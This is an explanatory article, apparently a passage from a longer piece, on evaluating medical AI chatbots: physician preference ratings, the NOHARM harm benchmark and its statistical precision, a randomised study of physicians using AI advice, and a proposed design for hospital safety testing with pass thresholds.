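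Physicians also vote without having used the answer to treat a patient, so a rating doesn't show how they would act on it. A physician might vote for an answer but ignore its most important recommendation in practice, or reject a dangerous answer on the website but follow similar advice on a busy ward.

### Measuring harm with NOHARM

David Wu and colleagues (not the Wu of MedArena) built the NOHARM benchmark, which measures harm without using preferences between answers. The team chose 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, from 16,399 electronic consultations at Stanford in which a primary care physician had asked a specialist about a patient. For each case, specialists also picked ten variants with changed details that should not affect the advice, for a total of 1,100 tasks.

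The team then listed actions a physician might take in each case. Eight language models proposed the actions, and physicians merged duplicates, leaving 4,249 options. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists in most cases, rated each option from 1 to 9, giving 12,747 ratings. A 9 means a plan should include the action and leaving it out could cause severe harm, while a 1 means carrying it out could cause severe harm. For a simple urinary infection, for instance, a good plan includes a urine test and a standard antibiotic, and prescribing opioids is an error.

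Each chatbot writes a plan in its own words, and an automated grader checks it for the listed actions. On a sample of 1,410 labels, the grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other (kappas of 0.80 and 0.78, respectively). Physicians agreed much less closely in the preference studies, probably because deciding which of two plans is better is harder than deciding whether a plan mentions a urine test.

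In the July 2026 version of the study, the advice carried a potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. In another version, covering 28 language models, the highest rate was 22.6%. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. The team scored a plan that reassured the patient and did nothing else, and it carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Every system did better than that, but the realistic alternative to a chatbot is usually a physician.

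#### How precise the harm rates are

The 1,100 tasks are less informative than 1,100 independent cases would be, because a model that fails on one version of a case tends to fail on the others. NOHARM reports an intraclass correlation of 0.5 to 0.85 within cases. With 11 versions of each case, the formula for grouped votes multiplies the variance by 6 to 9.5, so the full set is about as informative as 115 to 185 independent cases. A severe-error rate of 2.9% would then have a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 7%. The benchmark can distinguish a system with a rate near 3% from one near 20%, but not 1% from 2%.

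The rates may also be too low, because an error counts as severe only if all three raters gave it the most extreme score. If each rater independently recognised 80% of severe errors, all three would agree on only 51% of them, and the rest would drop to a milder category. The rates may be too high if the grader counts an action as omitted when the plan implied it without stating it. The team cautions that the figures are indicators for these selected cases, not rates of harm to real patients. The cases are mostly outpatient puzzles, so they don't show how a chatbot would perform in an emergency department.

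Physicians' preference for long answers may partly be a preference for safer ones, because longer plans in NOHARM covered more of the actions that patients needed. NOHARM deducts points for answers above about 1,570 characters to stop models from raising their scores by listing everything. The median preferred answer on MedArena was nearly three times that length, though the tasks differ.

#### A different order from the hospital study

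Clinical AI tools did better than general-purpose models on NOHARM, the reverse of the order in the NYU Langone hospital study. The two studies measured different things. In the hospital study, OpenEvidence fell furthest behind on clarity, which NOHARM doesn't reward, and harm flags didn't differ significantly between systems. But the difference in measures can't fully explain the reversal, because the hospital's physicians also complained more often about omissions from OpenEvidence's answers, and NOHARM mostly penalises omissions. The two studies also used different cases.

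The four clinical tools' scores on NOHARM didn't differ significantly, so chance could have produced the order behind Mullie's headline that Doximity outranked OpenEvidence.

Companies have continued to advertise their results. On November 29, 2026, Medscape announced a score of 88.6% on "NOHARM v2", ahead of competitors' published scores of 86.2%, 84.5% and 80.0%. A hospital can't work out a rate of severe errors from an overall score like this. Such publicity also gives developers a reason to tune their products to the benchmark, and the NOHARM team has made its dataset public, so a high score could reflect practice on those cases.

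### Whether general ratings predict harm

The NOHARM team compared its results with six other benchmarks, including LMArena's Elo ratings. Across all the models, the other benchmarks predicted severe-error rates fairly well, with a median R² (the share of the variation that a straight line explains) of 0.53. Among the top half of models on each benchmark, the median was only 0.09. For predicting NOHARM's overall score, the median R² was 0.62 across all the models and 0.20 among the top half.

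The team concludes that general benchmarks are weak predictors of safety among the best models. Part of the drop in R² among these models comes from their narrower range of ability. If ability were normally distributed and the underlying relationship were the same throughout, keeping only the top half would reduce an R² of 0.53 to about 0.29. The rest of the drop could be due to chance. With 14 models, a correlation of 0.3 (R² of 0.09) has a confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.7.

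The results give a hospital no reason to rely on the relationship between rating and safety among the best models, though they don't prove that it disappears there. A model hundreds of points below the leaders probably makes more severe errors than they do. Between two leading models, a difference of 20 or 30 points is poor evidence of which is safer. None of the six benchmarks used physicians' votes, which might predict harm better or worse than the public's.

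### What physicians did with the advice

The randomised study in the same paper shows how much can change between a chatbot's answer and a physician's decision. The 101 physicians were generalists, mostly in internal and family medicine. They wrote 606 plans in total, either without AI, with the supplied GPT-5.4 chat or with any resource. The NOHARM team graded all of them with the same rubrics and automated grader it used for the chatbots' plans.

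Physicians scored significantly higher when they could use AI, both with the supplied chat and with a free choice of resources (p < 0.001 for each), but they still scored well below the best models working alone. Judging by the chat logs, one reason may be that GPT-5.4 often recommended an action that the specialists considered essential, but the physician left it out of the plan. Other physicians hardly used the chat. Those who did typically sent a single message, and physicians who sent more did no better.

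Some of the gap between physicians and chatbots may come from how they write. Chatbots tend to spell everything out, while a busy physician may not write down an obvious step, such as asking the patient to return if symptoms worsen, and the grader would count that as an omission. The list of options also came from language models, so it may have matched what chatbots write better than what physicians write. Ignoring advice is also sometimes right. Joel Selanikio, the pediatrician who prefers OpenEvidence, told Spichak that following its every recommendation for every patient would be "crazy" and a huge waste of resources.

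Still, the study shows that the quality of a chatbot's answer is not the same as the quality of the plan a physician makes after reading it. Suppose chatbot A writes thorough answers that physicians like but skim, while chatbot B names the one essential test in its first sentence. A could have the higher rating even though B prevents more omissions. Testing this would require randomly assigning physicians to A or B and comparing their plans. The NOHARM team did not do this because it supplied only one chatbot.

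A better plan also doesn't necessarily make a patient healthier. MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi told Spichak that there isn't enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patient outcomes.

### What ratings do support

A rating is good evidence of which chatbot a particular group of physicians finds more useful on the questions they judged. This matters to a hospital because physicians won't consult a chatbot if they dislike its answers, and then it can't prevent any omissions. Physicians' judgments also capture relevance, clarity and fit with their work better than any fixed rubric.

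Ratings can reveal large differences in quality cheaply. Claude 3.5 Sonnet trailed the leader on MedArena by 260 points, a gap at which physicians would be expected to prefer the leader's answer more than 80% of the time. A hospital could reasonably leave such a model out of a more expensive safety test, provided the votes came from physicians and questions like its own.

The individual votes are also useful for finding dangerous answers. Suppose a strong model gives dangerous answers 2% of the time, physicians reject all of them, and it wins 90% of its other comparisons with a weak opponent. It then loses 11.8% of all its comparisons with that opponent. A specialist who reads 100 of those losses would find about 17 dangerous answers, compared with about two in 100 answers chosen at random. Losses to equally good opponents are less informative, because most of them are matters of taste.

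This search finds only errors that voters noticed, so it can't establish how common dangerous answers are. It can supply difficult cases for a test that measures how often dangerous answers occur.

### A design that would support a safety claim

A safety test should give every chatbot the same cases, drawn from the questions users will ask and chosen before anyone sees the answers. The cases should be independent, since variants of the same patient add little information. Some should stay unpublished so that developers can't train on them.

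The testers should also fix the scoring rules in advance and check them on new cases, as the company Cortico did for its diagnostic safety benchmark. According to *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, Cortico froze its rules, drew 250 new cases and had reviewers judge them blind. The rules failed three of the criteria Cortico had set beforehand, mostly on one group of cases. Cortico excluded that group and tested the rules on another 250 cases, where they met five of six criteria. Excluding cases is acceptable if the final claim does not cover them.

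Specialists in the field of each case should then judge the answers, without knowing which chatbot wrote them. Feng and colleagues showed that cases can be matched to specialists on a large scale, with physicians in 30 specialties. Safety testers could recruit in the same way, but independently of the companies, and ask the specialists to look for harm instead of choosing the answer they prefer. At least two specialists should check each answer, because one may miss an error. The testers could also plant known errors to estimate how many the specialists overlook.

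The results should give separate rates for mild, moderate and severe failures, each with an interval, and distinguish omissions from harmful recommendations. In a single average, many small successes would hide a few severe errors. NOHARM avoids this by giving a plan no points for a case if the plan contains any severe error.

#### A minimum standard before any ranking

A hospital should decide what rate of severe failures it can accept before it compares the chatbots, and require evidence that a chatbot's true rate is below that limit. Suppose the limit is 2% and the test has 600 independent cases. The hospital can be 95% confident that a chatbot's true rate is below 2% only if the chatbot has at most six severe failures, an observed rate of 1%. With 1,200 cases, the maximum is 15 failures.

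| Chatbot's true rate of severe failures | Chance of passing with 600 cases | Chance of passing with 1,200 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 97% | over 99% |
| 1% | 61% | 84% |
| 2% | 5% | 3% |

A small test therefore protects patients, but a chatbot that is safe enough will often fail it. This would give companies a reason to pay for larger tests, whereas a rule based only on the observed failure rate would reward companies that ran small tests and got lucky. Setting the limit is a clinical judgement, and one sensible reference is the failure rate of physicians who answer the same cases without AI.

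The hospital can then rank the passing chatbots by physicians' preferences, cost or speed, but often can't rank them by safety score. On 900 new cases, Cortico gave Claude Opus 5.5 the top score among 20 models, 73.5, but could not distinguish it from the next four, which scored between 68.5 and 71.1. It did distinguish the two models in 140 of the 190 possible pairs, or 86 with a wider interval, and found that Llama 3.1 8B did worse than a rule that escalates every patient. Fixed cases are therefore better for excluding unsafe models than for choosing among the best.

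Automated grading could reduce the cost, but only with careful checks. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa used a jury of five language models to score 2,849 answers for seven kinds of harm, without a specialist's rubric for each case. Gemma 3 gave social-harm scores about twice the jury's average, while Qwen 2.5 Coder gave informational-harm scores 0.40 times the average. Taking the jury's median limits the influence of any one model, but the share of answers flagged still depends on which models are on the jury. One of the five had also generated the answers. A rubric from specialists, as in NOHARM, gives the grader a narrower task, and specialists could check every severe failure it reports and a random sample of the answers it passes.

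A chatbot that passes the fixed cases should next be tested in a randomised trial in which physicians write plans either with it or with their usual resources. The hospital would also have to repeat the fixed-case test whenever the company changed the model. The *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard* from ARISE, the research group behind NOHARM, puts the computing cost of a full run at roughly $125 to $400 for a large model, so the specialists' time would be the main expense.
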